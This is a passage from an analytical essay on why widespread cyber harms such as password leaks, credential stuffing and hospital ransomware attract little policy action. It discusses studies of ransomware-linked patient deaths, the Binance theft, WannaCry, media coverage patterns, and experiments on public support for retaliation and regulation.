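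In a typical case, a thief copies an online shop's customer database. A careful shop stores only a scrambled version of each password, so the thief uses a program to scramble millions of likely passwords in the same way and look for matches, then sells the recovered passwords. An investigator can still trace the leak at this stage, because the shop may have logs of the intrusion and anyone who obtains the list for sale can compare it with the shop's customers.

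The buyer merges the list with dozens of others, removes the duplicates and resells the result as one large file of email addresses and passwords. The passwords usually can't be traced after this, because the combined file need not record where each one came from.

Another criminal then runs a program that tries each pair on email services, a technique called credential stuffing. It works on a customer who used the same password for the shop and her email. The criminal uses her inbox to reset her payment account's password and transfers the money out. The payment company sees a login with the correct details, and the customer sees only that her money is gone. Even if the shop tells her about its breach, she can't show that it caused her loss, because the criminal could also have got her password from another leak or a fake website.

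The FBI has no category for losses from leaked passwords. It reports about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, but its accompanying warning is about criminals who trick customers by posing as a bank's support staff. The share of those losses that came from leaked passwords is unknown.

### Deaths among hospital patients

Tracing harm is even harder when the damage happens away from the computer. Van den Berg and Kuipers (2022) point out in *Vulnerabilities and Cyberspace* that people sometimes can't tell that a crisis in the physical world began with an act in cyberspace. If a cyberattack delays a hospital patient's scan and the patient dies, the immediate cause of death is still a condition such as a stroke or an infection.

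The best evidence that ransomware kills people is *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), the published version of the hospital study by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay. They used bills from Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. For the draft, they identified 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

The researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, and compared them with patients who had entered the same hospital in the previous five weeks and left before the attack. Comparing overall death rates before and during the attack would be misleading, because hospitals turn patients away during an attack and treat a different mix of people.

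This creates another problem, since people who are still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than people who have gone home. Before adjusting for illness, the researchers found that such patients were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die even at hospitals that nobody had attacked. They therefore made the same comparison at similar hospitals in the same state, but in a different region so that these hospitals would not be receiving diverted patients. The estimate is the difference between the two gaps:

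effect of the attack = (death rate of patients still in hospital − death rate of patients already discharged, at attacked hospitals) − (the same difference at comparison hospitals)

The in-hospital death rate rose by an estimated 1.27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 3.7 percent. The standard error of 0.44 implies a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. A second comparison, with hospitals attacked only later, gave an increase of 1.40 points. The two estimates correspond to relative increases of 34 and 38 percent. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital remained unlikely but became more likely during an attack.

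The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. When Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, the main estimate fell only to 1.15 points, but its range then just included zero. The draft by McGlave and colleagues had put the increase at 0.77 points and found no increase in deaths within 30 days. Attacks may mostly have hastened deaths that would have come within weeks, or an increase in hospital deaths may have been too small to detect among the many deaths that happen elsewhere. But the draft found a larger increase, of 1.3 to 1.9 points, in the 31 attacks that, according to news reports, led to diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths.

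Straw and colleagues cite the same research's estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. The real total is probably higher, because the data leave out younger patients and people with private Medicare plans.

A cyberattack on one hospital may also harm patients at others nearby. Straw and colleagues describe a study of hospitals near one that had been attacked. The share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function at the nearby hospitals fell from 40 to 4.5 percent, though such studies involve few patients. Neprash and colleagues looked at many attacks and found no clear increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals.

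The evidence from England is weaker. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found higher death rates in 2017 at hospitals that the WannaCry ransomware had disrupted. The difference was about 7 points on a type of index that usually sets expected deaths at 100. An attack that lasted days could hardly have raised deaths over a whole year by that much, so the affected hospitals probably differed in other ways.

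### Statistical deaths and named victims

Nobody can name any of the 69 to 76 people. Suppose 100 patients would normally die, and 134 die during an attack. All 134 were ill enough to be in hospital, each death certificate gives a medical cause, and nothing distinguishes the extra 34 from the rest. A researcher can be fairly confident that the attack killed people, even though every family has good reason to think their relative would have died anyway.

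The Synnovis attack came closer to having an identifiable victim. It forced the two worst-affected hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Laboratories could not match blood to patients, so hospitals had to use type O, which most people can receive.

In 2025, a year after the attack, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during it. The hospital's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* lists a long wait for a blood test result among several contributing factors. heise online's *England* calls the death directly attributable to the delay, which is a stronger claim than the hospital's statement supports. The hospital did not publicly identify the patient.

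In the best-known earlier case, ransomware shut down systems at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, in September 2020. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with a life-threatening condition of the aorta had to go to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died, and prosecutors considered charging the hackers with negligent homicide. They had to show that the delay had made a decisive difference, but the medical evidence indicated that she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. They dropped that part of the case two months later. Straw and colleagues still cite news reports that blamed the attack for her death.

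The prosecutors had to consider whether a particular patient would have lived without the attack, while Neprash's team estimated how many more patients died than usual. Ransomware could therefore kill dozens of people without any individual case meeting the legal test for causation.

An American lawsuit came closer to a ruling. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes an attack that locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days in 2019. The suit alleged that staff missed signs of distress in a baby's heartbeat because they could not see the fetal monitoring. The baby suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. The parties have since settled, so no court decided what caused the death.

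### Are the losses really large?

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still find the total modest. The FBI's $20.9 billion is about $60 per American. The US road safety agency put the economic cost of crashes in 2019 at $340 billion. Crashes killed more than 36,000 people that year, or about 100 a day, which is more than the ransomware deaths among Medicare patients over six years.

Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, made a similar argument about companies in 2016. He estimated that a typical cyber incident cost a company less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of its annual revenue. Many firms lose more than that to theft or unpaid bills. If his estimate is right, companies may be spending a reasonable amount on security given what they stand to lose.

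The road comparison exaggerates the difference, because the crash estimate includes medical care and lost work, while the FBI adds up only what victims report. Romanosky's figure covers costs to the company and leaves out its customers' losses, such as money taken from a payment account. The cost of a typical incident is also a poor guide to the total cost if a few very large incidents account for much of it.

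### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange where customers trade and store digital money, was one of those very large incidents. Hackers broke into its hot wallets, the stores of cryptocurrency that an exchange keeps connected to the internet. EconoTimes' *Binance Says It Replenished 95% of Its Estimated $6.3 Billion Loss* (2026) puts the break-in at about 4:05 p.m. New York time on 29 October 2026. The theft took only minutes, according to Scripps News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). The estimated $6.3 billion loss equals about 30 percent of all the losses in the FBI's million complaints for 2025.

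The theft meets Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event far better than a password leak does. It was sudden, it was the largest cyber theft on record, and it struck one company with a definable group of customers. Officials and the public learned of it at almost the same time. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, called for stronger accountability the next day (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to $6.3 Billion Binance Hack*, 2026). A cyber incident can therefore be concentrated and highly visible without injuries or physical damage.

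Customers suffered much less harm than the headline suggested. Binance promised to cover their losses from its own assets and reopened withdrawals on 1 November. Customers then took out $3.6 billion more than they put in, which Claims Journal's *Binance Details $3.6 Billion in Net Outflows After Cyber Theft* (2026) calls a relatively soft blow. *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the company had reimbursed its users by 3 December, although its emergency fund held only about $500 million, less than a tenth of what the hackers had taken.

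## Why does widespread cyber harm draw so little attention?

A senior member of Congress issued a statement within a day of the $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026, although the exchange promised to cover its customers' losses. People who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost $20.9 billion, more than three times as much, but in about a million separate incidents, which gave politicians no single event to respond to. Psychologists, economists and political scientists offer several explanations for this difference, some about why people fail to notice a harm or mind it much, and others about why nothing happens even when people do mind.

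### Dread and named victims

In *Perception of risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) examined why people fear some hazards far more than death statistics would suggest. He drew on studies in which people rated hazards on qualities such as familiarity and how many people they could kill at once. Most of these qualities could be grouped into two dimensions. Dread is high when a hazard seems severe, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. "Unknown risk" is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* notes that plane crashes frighten people more than heart disease, although heart disease kills far more people, one at a time and in different places.

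Slovic also thought that people treat an accident as a signal. A train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little alarm, because people already understand trains and know that they sometimes crash. A small accident at a nuclear plant can alarm a whole country because it suggests that worse is to come. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) built a wider theory on this idea to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern. Password leaks are as familiar as train wrecks, so people learn little from one more.

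*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto et al., 2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers about seven digital threats. They rated credential theft, identity theft and malware as the riskiest, with scores close to the top of the scale, but their ratings of dread were only moderate. Slovic's theory would predict roughly this for a harm that people take seriously but aren't terrified of. However, all seven threats were digital, so the survey can't show that people dread credential theft less than a plane crash. *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour* (van Schaik, Jeske et al., 2017) surveyed 436 British and American students about 16 online hazards. Identity theft was again among the hazards seen as riskiest, and dread and catastrophic potential helped predict how risky a hazard seemed.

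People may also care more about one identifiable victim than about a statistic. In the experiments reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), participants gave more than twice as much money to a named child as to a cause described with numbers. When the researchers pointed out this discrepancy, people gave less to the child and no more to the cause. If the effect is real, the dozens of Medicare patients whom ransomware probably killed would attract less concern because nobody can say who they were.

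The experimental evidence for this effect has since become much weaker. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found no effect, with an estimate precise enough to rule out all but a tiny one. But small donations in an experiment are a poor model of a legislature, and named people do seem to matter in some political histories. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, recall that AIDS had been killing Americans for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Hudson was famous as well as identifiable, so his case is weak evidence of what effect the death of an unknown hospital patient would have.

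### Who pays for weak security

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that systems often fail because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses from failure. Economists call a cost that falls on somebody else an externality. Anderson and Moore's best-known example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain the burden of proof usually fell on the customer. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and fraud than American banks, because their staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously and became careless.

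Suppose an online shop has a million customers. An extra login check would cost it $300,000 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10 to 4 percent. A breach would cost the shop $2 million and its customers an average of $20 each, or $20 million in total. The yearly benefit of the check is the reduction in risk multiplied by the loss:

- for the shop alone: 0.06 × $2 million = $120,000
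- for the shop and its customers together: 0.06 × $22 million = $1.32 million

The check is worth more than four times its price, but a shop that considers only its own losses won't buy it. The shop would break even on the check if the law made it pay 15 percent of its customers' losses, since 0.06 × ($2 million + $3 million) = $300,000, the price of the check. But a customer can rarely prove which leak caused her loss. A shop's incentive to buy the check may also be weaker in practice than in this example, because the typical incident in Romanosky's estimate costs a company far less than $2 million.

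Externalities explain careless password storage better than they explain ransomware or cyber harm as a whole. A company that can't open its own files loses business immediately, so it has a strong reason of its own to prevent a ransomware attack. Part of the harm still falls on others when the victim is a hospital or a supplier that many firms depend on. Externalities also explain why firms do too little about security, but not why the public and lawmakers don't make them do more.

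### Many small losers and a few organised firms

In the example, the missing login check costs each customer an average of $1.20 a year. Few people would join a campaign over that amount, but a shop facing a bill of $300,000 a year has good reason to pay a trade association to oppose the rule. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a large group benefit from a better law whether or not they helped to win it, so most leave the work to others. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise much more easily.

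The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the argument in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who pays for a policy and who benefits. A rule that imposes large costs on a few firms and gives everyone else a small benefit should normally fail. Such rules do sometimes pass, but Wilson thought they needed a skilled advocate who could stir up public feeling, often with the help of a scandal, as in Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars. On this view, a salient incident briefly gives an unorganised public some of the influence that organised firms always have.

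American cybersecurity law has examples of both kinds of politics. In 2012 a group of senators proposed security standards for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and it failed to get enough votes even after its sponsors made the standards voluntary. In 2007 the retail group TJX disclosed that hackers had stolen tens of millions of card numbers. Banks and credit unions, which had to pay for replacement cards, knew what the breach had cost them and already had their own associations. Within months Minnesota passed a law making retailers pay such costs if they had kept card data they should have deleted.

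These two cases suggest that whether the losers can organise matters more than how much they lose in total, though two cases can't establish this. Olson's argument taken alone is also too pessimistic, because every American state eventually passed a breach notification law even though the benefits are spread over millions of people.

### Too many breach notices

Breach fatigue is the idea that people stop reacting to data breaches because they hear about so many. According to Bloomberg Law's *Companies' Reporting of Cyber Incidents in EU Jumped in 2025* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper found that organisations reported more than 400 breaches a day to data protection authorities in the European Union in 2025, 22 percent more than in the previous year. Many of these breaches are trivial, because European law counts even an email sent to the wrong person. New laws requiring firms to disclose incidents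 also contributed to the increase.

*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, a 2016 RAND Corporation survey, found that among Americans who remembered receiving a breach notice, only 11 percent stopped dealing with the company and 77 percent were highly satisfied with its response. People may have stayed because of fatigue, as the survey is often taken to show, or because they had judged, perhaps correctly, that the breach would do them little harm. To show fatigue, a researcher would need to follow the same people through several notices and find that they reacted less each time.

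Many people may pay little attention to breaches because they don't know they were affected, rather than because they are tired of notices. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, showed 413 people details of breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The participants had not known about 74 percent of these breaches.

Repetition doesn't always dull attention, as the air crashes of 1978 and 1979 showed. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm* describes research on why one event dominates the news for a week or more while a similar event does not. A media storm needs a dramatic event, some free space in the news, and "fuel", which includes similar items in recent news. Two crashes in a year look like a pattern that somebody ought to investigate, but when hundreds of breaches happen every day, another one adds nothing to an already familiar pattern.

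### Creeping crises

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, who study how governments handle crises, combine slow harm and weak attention in the concept of a creeping crisis. Such a crisis has no clear beginning or end, unlike an air crash. They define it as a threat to values that a society widely shares or systems on which life depends, and it develops over time and across places. Smaller events give warning of it, but political and public attention varies, and the authorities respond only partly or not enough.

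Boin and colleagues treat a threat's development and the attention it receives as separate variables. A threat can grow for years while attention stays low. Attention can also jump after a minor incident and fall again while the threat continues to grow. Dealing well with a symptom may even make matters worse, because people conclude that the problem is solved. After a password leak, for example, a firm can sensibly reset its customers' passwords, apologise and close the case, but the customers will go on using the leaked passwords elsewhere.

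The concept of a creeping crisis describes password leaks well, and Boin and colleagues list leaks of personal data among the episodes of such a crisis. But it would be circular to say that governments neglect leaks because leaks are a creeping crisis, since an inadequate response is part of the definition. It is also hard to tell in advance which slow problems will turn into disasters, a difficulty Boin and colleagues acknowledge when they ask how a creeping crisis differs from a long-lasting social problem. The claim that managing small incidents can take attention away from their common cause is more useful, because researchers could check it against the history of a particular threat.

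### WannaCry

WannaCry, a ransomware attack that began on 12 May 2017, spread around the world within hours. Maria Prevezianou analyses it as a creeping crisis in a chapter of *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021). The table is based on her account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From about 2012 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) uses a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own hacking |
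| July 2016 | Two official reviews warn of weak data security in English healthcare |
| Summer 2016 | A group called the Shadow Brokers begins to publish stolen hacking tools |
| March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch, an update that repairs the flaw |
| March and April 2017 | NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, tells hospitals to install it |
| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw |
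| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry uses EternalBlue to infect computers worldwide |
| June 2017 | NotPetya, a more destructive program, spreads through the same flaw |
| 2019 | WannaCry is still infecting computers without the patch |

The NSA could have told Microsoft about the flaw immediately, but it kept the flaw secret because it wanted to use it and estimated that nobody else would find it. This was a very large externality, since the agency got the benefit of the secret while other people bore most of the risk. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch two months before the attack.

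WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file. It searched the internet for computers that still had the flaw, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom of $300 in Bitcoin, which doubled after three days. It infected more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries in a day. Renault halted production at several factories, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments and operations. The spread slowed when Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in the program, not knowing that the worm would stop if the address existed.

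Prevezianou argues that politicians and the public paid too little attention to the danger, and there is strong evidence of this from before the attack. About a month earlier, security researchers had found computers already hacked with the NSA's methods. They warned their clients, but few people outside the industry took notice. But the attack itself made headlines in many countries, and Prevezianou does not measure how long the coverage lasted. The clearest sign that attention was brief is that so many computers still lacked the patch when NotPetya struck the next month.

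The English health service lacked enforcement as well as attention. NHS Digital knew about the flaw and sent out its alerts in time. It had inspected 88 of 236 hospital trusts before the WannaCry attack, and none had passed. But it had no power to make a trust fix anything, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its advice. The department published its response to the two reviews of 2016 in July 2017, a year after receiving them and two months after WannaCry. The attack may have sped up the response, though the dates alone can't prove that.

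Prevezianou sees WannaCry as a warning of something worse. She may be right, but her prediction cannot be tested because she does not say when the larger crisis will happen or what it will involve. Without those details, nearly any incident could count as a warning of a disaster that has yet to happen.

### Which cyber incidents make the news

In *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, Maschmeyer and Smeets describe two cases that suggest reporters prefer visible damage. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky revealed The Mask, a very advanced hacking group that had been spying on governments and energy companies since at least 2007. The Mask got little coverage, while Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics, got more than 2,000 news stories.

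Their 2024 statistical study with Christos Makridis gives this idea less support than one would expect. They collected security companies' reports on hacking operations, counted the news stories about each one and looked for characteristics that went with more coverage. Disruptive or destructive operations got more stories than spying, but the difference was not statistically significant. Attacks on military or financial targets got less coverage than others. Whether the hackers came from Russia, China, Iran or North Korea made no significant difference. The clearest predictor of coverage was a novel technique, the use of a "zero-day" (a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to repair).

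Together, these characteristics explained only a little of the variation in coverage. Some of the rest may depend on what else is in the news that week. WannaCry is an exception to the finding about zero-days, since Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw it used.

The study covers only operations that security companies chose to publicise, many of them the work of governments. Maschmeyer and Smeets describe a "double bias", in which companies select what to report and journalists then select from those reports. The findings may not hold for an ordinary password leak or a ransomware attack on a small firm. The study also compares hacking operations only with each other, so it can't show whether hacking as a whole gets less coverage than air crashes do.

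*EU Media Reporting Tracker* (Borrett 2023) compared the database of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) with coverage in 30 leading news outlets in nine EU countries to measure what the press leaves out. The outlets had reported only 5.5 percent of the incidents recorded since January 2023, and 14.6 percent of those aimed at EU countries. They mentioned none of the 76 incidents added in October 2023.

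Attacks that overload or deface a website made up a third of the incidents the outlets reported, but only a sixth of those in the database. Such attacks are easy to see and often do little lasting harm. Data theft, which can do much more harm, was under-reported. The average incident reached the news six months after it began, and one took more than four years. Much of that delay probably comes from victims rather than journalists, because victims need time to discover a theft and may take longer to admit it. The delay confirms that data theft usually fails Birkland's test of simultaneous discovery.

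The tracker includes only incidents with a political side, such as attacks on governments or attacks by state-backed hackers, which leaves out most ordinary crime. It also ignores articles behind a paywall, so the true coverage must be higher than 5.5 percent. The pattern seems fairly stable, since a later edition of EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* gives 6 percent and an average delay of eight months.

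Buse and Meissner's *Much Ado About Hacking* analysed 581 articles published on the websites of six quality newspapers in Germany, Britain and the United States between April 2017 and July 2018. Most of the articles were about current events, and very few returned to past ones. Among those mainly about cyber threats, 61 percent dealt with specific attacks and damage, and only 10 percent with specific security measures. About 28 percent told the story through its effects on individual people, but the American share was only 12 percent. Buse and Meissner also conclude that newspapers neglect cybercrime, which was the main topic of just 2 percent of the articles. This is less convincing, because nearly half of the articles fell into a broad "hacking" category that could easily include crimes. The sample also began just before WannaCry, which may be why more than half of the articles were British.

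Journalists have to work to make readers care about a technical failure. Josephine Wolff's *Reporting on Technical Cybersecurity Breaches for Non-Technical Audiences* uses the example of DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose digital certificates helped browsers decide which websites to trust. Hackers broke into it in 2011. The *New York Times* began its first article with hackers posing as Google to spy on people in Iran, and did not name DigiNotar until the fifth paragraph. That was good journalism, but it meant many readers would remember the spying and not the weakness that made it possible. *History Repeating Itself*, which examines a British newspaper's archive, finds that later stories keep citing a few incidents as examples, and calls these "touchpoints".

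### Is the shortage one of attention or of action?

The public does worry about cyberattacks. Americans surveyed in 2017 rated criminal hacking as a greater risk than global warming, air pollution or hazardous waste, according to WeLiveSecurity (2017), a news site run by the security company ESET. ESET sells protection against hackers, which is a reason for some caution about its survey, but independent polls also found widespread worry. In both 2014 and 2017, Gallup found that more than 60 percent of Americans worried at least occasionally about hackers stealing their personal or card details, more than worried about burglary or mugging. The high ratings Italian workers gave in Carbone and colleagues' 2025 survey suggest that this worry has not faded, although the surveys asked different people different questions.

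So people do care about cyber harm even though they have seen no catastrophe, but they may not direct their worry at anyone who could change the rules. Only 14 percent of the participants in Mayer and colleagues' study correctly blamed outside causes, such as the hacked company or the hackers, for their exposure. Many blamed their own habits with email and passwords. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, by contrast, it was obvious which company's oil had spilled. The Italian workers thought on average that they were less at risk than other people of the same age and expertise, and those who worked in IT thought so most strongly. Someone who thinks hacking is a serious problem, but mainly for other people, has little reason to write to a legislator about it.

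Disasters may also be holding people's attention less than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* proposes that COVID-19, with its flood of information, misinformation and political division, left people less responsive to later disasters. The study compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and found significantly less interest in the two later groups. The sample is small, and storms differ in strength and in where they land. Even if the effect is real, it can't explain why cyber harm was neglected in the first place, because the warnings before WannaCry were ignored three years before the pandemic. But it could mean that a cyber incident now has to be more dramatic to get the same response.

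More attention would not necessarily lead to more prevention. *Defocusing disasters*, by Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, models climate policy when a disaster makes people more aware of the danger but also uses up the money for dealing with it, because the government has to rebuild. In the model, worse disasters can make preventive policy less likely. Cyberattacks rarely strain a national budget, but a hospital or city that has just paid to restore its computers could face the same trade-off, though nobody has tested the model on such cases.

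On balance, the problem looks more like a lack of action than a lack of attention, though attention also fades before anyone has to act. A bigger incident would draw more attention, but it would not by itself make firms pay for their customers' losses or give a body like NHS Digital the power to enforce its warnings. Somebody would have to use the incident to get those changes made, and the public would have to want them. Survey experiments can test public support for such changes more directly than polls about worry can.

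## Would a deadly cyberattack change what the public demands?

Since the early 1990s, American officials have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would shock the country as Japan's attack on the US fleet did in 1941. Some thought only such an attack would make the country act. If they are right, a deadly cyberattack should change what people want from their government in a way that stolen passwords don't. Political scientists have tested part of this idea by showing people invented news reports of cyberattacks, some deadly and some not.

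### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known warning in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, an October 2012 speech to business executives in New York. He described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating a city's water or shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". His main example of an attack that had already happened was much milder, a virus called Shamoon that had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

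Panetta called the present a "pre-9/11 moment" and urged Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, the critical infrastructure bill that the Chamber of Commerce opposed. In Kingdon's terms, he had a proposal ready and was trying to open a policy window by warning of a disaster that had not happened, but the bill failed.

At least one person giving such warnings did not believe them literally. In a 2013 radio report, WFAE's *Is All The Talk About Cyberwarfare Just Hype?*, James Lewis, a cyber expert at a Washington think tank, recalled telling one of "the leading hypers" that there would be no Pearl Harbor. The man agreed, but he wanted people to pay attention. Lewis said some officials exaggerated because they believed democracies do nothing until they have had a disaster. He thought they were probably right about democracies but had overdone the warnings. That same week, the director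 of national intelligence had called an attack on critical infrastructure the top threat to the country, though in his written assessment he described the chance of a major one within two years as "remote".

Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, call this threat inflation, meaning that elites create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. They compare it to the months before the Iraq War, when officials made claims the public could not check and newspapers repeated them. According to one widely cited cybersecurity report, outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins reply that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked, so the number of probes is weak evidence of the danger. They also point out that companies selling security to the government profit from alarm.

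In *Stoking Cyber Fears* (2012), his reply to Panetta, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed about the money and feared that such talk would start an arms race. But he thought industry had done too little to protect critical infrastructure. He blamed externalities, such as the risk that a chemical plant leaves to its neighbours, and this argument for regulation holds even if no catastrophe has happened.

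Other critics say that doom scenarios draw attention to the wrong dangers. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a history of the phrase from 1991 to 2016, found that officials drove the warnings and the news media repeated them uncritically. Many people have since argued that this left the United States focused on the wrong threat when Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 election. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) criticises a British minister's warning that Russia could cut off power to millions, arguing that such talk distracts from ransomware, espionage and the basic precautions that many organisations still neglect.

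These critics argue from examples, and none of them measures how much attention the scenarios take away from ordinary security. Panetta's speech is a partial counterexample, since he used his scenario to ask for baseline standards and complained that too few companies had invested in even basic security. The critics' doubts about the prediction itself are better supported. Schneier (2018), in *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?*, thought that no such attack had happened mainly because there are very few terrorists, and he quoted another expert who said that anyone who wants a blackout would do better to bomb the power lines.

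### Deaths and support for retaliation

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, ran the most detailed test of whether deaths change what the public demands. They recruited 607 Americans, 597 Britons and 644 Israelis and randomly assigned each person to watch one of four television news reports or to a control group that saw none. In two reports, terrorists derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the other two, they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each pair included one cyberattack and one conventional attack. The clips imitated real broadcasters, such as NBC News and Sky News, and participants learned only afterwards that the events were fictional.

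Participants then rated their support for missile strikes and cyberattacks against the attacker's military and civilian targets on a scale from 1 to 6. The deadly cyberattack produced about as much support as the deadly conventional one. Support was about 0.4 points lower after the cyber theft. The type of attack affected support among British and Israeli participants but not among Americans. Political views mattered about as much as the type of attack, and each step to the right on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.2 to 0.3 points more support.

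Shandler and colleagues conclude that people want retaliation for a cyberattack as strongly as for conventional terrorism only if the attack kills. But the derailment and the theft they compare differ in more than the number of deaths. The derailment also wrecks a train and could have happened to anyone who travels by rail. A derailment that everyone survived would have been a better comparison than the theft.

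The control group is a bigger problem for the idea that deaths create a demand for action. People who had watched nothing supported retaliation as strongly as those who had seen a report of seven deaths. In a follow-up with 737 people, the researchers found that control participants had imagined an attack with many casualties. So the experiment shows that people want less retaliation when they learn that an attack caused only financial losses. It can't show that deaths raise support above its usual level, because people already imagine deaths when asked about an unspecified attack. Ryan Shandler makes a similar point in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, saying that people who don't know who is behind an attack "conjure visions of doom".

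In the same study, participants who saw any of the attacks became angrier and more anxious, but only anger helped explain support for retaliation. For cyberattacks, increased anger accounted for 0.10 points of support. The researchers did not assign anger at random, so something else about angry people could explain part of this. *Terrified or Enraged?* addresses that weakness with an experiment on conventional terrorism, which varied both the news that 5,499 Americans saw and the emotion it encouraged them to feel. Anger again increased support for retaliation, and it was the dominant emotion in social media posts after sixteen real attacks.

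Deaths matter less when people decide what to call an attack. According to the data record for *Public Opinion & Cyber-Terrorism*, a study in three countries, people classed the release of sensitive data as terrorism to the same extent as an attack that caused an explosion. A leak can therefore seem very serious to the public. But people were reluctant to use the word "terrorism" when the attacker was unknown or a hacker collective, and most password leaks come from unidentified thieves.

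### Surveillance and security rules

In *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, Shandler, Dor and Canetti (2022) list three political effects of cyberattacks: lost trust in government, demands for military action and acceptance of fewer civil liberties. They do not list support for making companies protect their systems. Military retaliation may deter the next attacker, but it isn't policy learning, because it would not make a railway secure its signals or a shop store its passwords properly.

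Three experiments on policies at home disagree about whether deaths matter:

- **Deaths change which policies people prefer.** Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, showed 1,022 Israelis television reports of deadly or non-deadly attacks on national infrastructure. Exposure increased support for strict cybersecurity regulation by making people feel more threatened. People who saw deadly attacks tended to favour making the government alert citizens to attacks, while those who saw non-deadly ones were more in favour of oversight.
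- **Deaths make no difference.** Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies*, tested support for several kinds of surveillance in the United States, Britain and Israel. Neither the type of attack nor its deadliness changed people's answers. Nationality did, with Israelis generally the most favourable and Americans the least.
- **Only deaths matter.** Snider, Hefetz and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting with Threat*, ran two experiments in Britain with reports of cyber and conventional terrorism. Only deadly attacks increased support for surveillance.

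The last two results conflict directly, because both studies asked British participants about surveillance. Details of the reports or the questions may explain the difference. Until someone finds out which, it is safer to assume that any effect of deaths on support for surveillance is fragile and long-standing national attitudes matter more.

The 2021 Israeli study by Snider and colleagues comes closest to measuring support for the rules that would prevent leaks and ransomware. Its result contradicts the Pearl Harbor argument, because non-deadly attacks were enough to increase support for oversight. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019), a review of earlier research, also reports that victims demand both surveillance and stronger regulation. But the Israeli study focused on intrusive policies, including ones that limit citizens' privacy, and someone who wants the state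 to watch the internet more closely may have no opinion on how a shop should store passwords.

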